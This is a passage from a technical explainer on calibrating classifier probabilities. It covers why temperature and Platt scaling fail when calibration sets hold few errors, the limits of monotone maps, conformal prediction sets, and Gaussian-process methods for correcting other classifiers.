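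### Calibration sets with too few mistakes

A correction can be worse than none if the calibration set contains very few errors. This probably explains why the support vector machine scored only 0.047 bits on Crabs in 2005, despite its 2.0% error rate. Kuss and Rasmussen used Platt scaling to get its probabilities, and they note that the fitted map can be poor if the held-out cases include too few errors. At that error rate, only about four of the 180 crabs available for fitting in each round would be misclassified. If the four mistakes among the 200 test crabs account for nearly all the lost information, each accounts for about 48 bits, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 4 in 10¹⁵ for the correct sex.

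Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling has the same weakness. If the classifier is right on every calibration case, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, so the best temperature is zero and every prediction becomes certain. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reports an example from a network that classified radar images of vehicles. Its accuracy was 100% on the validation set and 97.9% on the test set. Fitting the temperature gave T = 0.03, which raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.021 and the log loss from 0.08 to 0.51.

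As a safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never add confidence. This suits neural networks, which tend to be over-confident, but an over-cautious Laplace classifier needs a correction that adds confidence. Smoothing the calibration labels, which they also suggest, is better for such a classifier.

Even with enough data, these corrections don't always help. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five of them to 21 kinds of classifier, none a Gaussian process, on two-class tabular data. Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases, and isotonic regression slightly raised the average. Two other methods did better:

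- Beta calibration fits separate weights to ln p and ln(1 − p). It lowered the average log loss by 13.7% and helped in 67.1% of cases.
- Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice, with the new case given each label in turn. It lowered the average by 14.2%.

Correction often made the strongest classifiers worse. This may be partly because every correction took its calibration cases from the training data, which left fewer cases for training.

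### What a monotone map can't recover

All three maps preserve the order of the predictions, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates. They can therefore change the classifier's confidence but can't add information about which cases are more likely to belong to a class.

In the factory example, a temperature of 0.19 correctly moves the predicted probability for familiar parts to 0.97 but leaves isolated parts at 0.503, because multiplying log-odds close to zero by about five still gives log-odds close to zero. Isotonic regression can correct the probabilities for both familiar and isolated parts. The original classifier gives each isolated part a probability of either 0.5006 or 0.4994 of being sound. Of the parts given 0.5006, 85% are sound, compared with 15% of those given 0.4994, so a step at 0.5 is enough to correct them. But this correction depends on differences of about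 0.001, which sampling noise in an MCMC run could easily hide.

If the isolated parts were nine length-scales from the data instead of three, μ\* would be so close to zero that all their probabilities would round to exactly 0.5 in double precision. Any map from old to new probabilities would then have to give all of these parts the same value. The best value is their overall frequency, which is 0.5 if half of them are sound. The new kernel could still separate them by their similarity to labelled parts in the one measurement that matters.

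A correction can also do this if it uses the inputs as well as the probability. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* adjusts each confidence according to its learned local error. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) first applies an ordinary correction, then uses the classifier's internal features to reduce the remaining errors. Such methods need enough calibration cases in each region, so they are least reliable where labels are scarce. A Gaussian process also tends to predict 0.5 in those regions.

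### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a simple version, each calibration case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label. With n calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. The prediction set for a new case contains every label whose score doesn't exceed the threshold. The coverage is at least 90% on average if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be calibrated.

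With the original Laplace probabilities and the 400 held-out parts as the calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 361st smallest score, 0.4994. Every prediction set then contains only the more probable label. If new parts behave like the held-out ones, coverage is 91% overall, but 97% for familiar parts and 85% for isolated ones. The guarantee allows this gap because it applies only to the average over all cases. With a 95% target, the isolated parts get both labels, so their sets always contain the correct label but don't help identify it.

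These sets depend only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling would not change them in this two-class example. Conformal prediction is therefore useful for decisions that require a guaranteed error rate, but not for those that require the probability that a particular part is faulty.

### Corrections for regression only

Several recent methods for recalibrating Gaussian processes don't apply to class labels:

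- The regression experiments in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* use a procedure that averages (y − μ\*)²/σ\*² over held-out cases and multiplies the predictive variances by the result.
- Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, keep the mean of one Gaussian process and take the width of the intervals from a second one, whose kernel parameters they choose for calibration.
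- Pion and Vazquez offer two methods for exact observations. One builds a conformal distribution from leave-one-out errors, and the other replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible bell-shaped curve.

All of these methods require the distance between a measured value and its prediction, but a class label only records which class occurred. One could apply them to a classifier that turns labels into regression targets, but they would then calibrate the predictions of those targets, not the class probabilities.

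### Gaussian processes that correct other classifiers

A Gaussian process can also be used to correct a classifier's probabilities. In 2019, Wenger and colleagues placed a Gaussian process prior on a function g that maps a classifier's score for a class to a corrected score, with the same g for every class. A softmax of the corrected scores gives the new probabilities. The prior mean of g leaves the original probabilities unchanged, so the method makes no correction where calibration data are missing. This is safer than returning every prediction to 0.5. But like the simpler maps, g depends only on the score, so it can't separate cases with identical scores.

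More recently, Lee and Kim let the correction depend on a network's internal features as well. They fit a Gaussian process regression to the difference between correctness, coded 1 or 0, and confidence, and add the predicted difference to the network's confidence. On radar images, one network classified only 76% of test cases correctly and had an ECE of 0.183. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.169. A Gaussian process on the features of a single layer lowered it to between 0.088 and 0.144, depending on the layer and on how they summarised its features. A version that combined all the layers lowered it to 0.085 and avoided the need to choose a layer, which would require test labels. But the combined version raised the log loss, while temperature scaling lowered it, so its lower ECE doesn't mean its probabilities are better overall.
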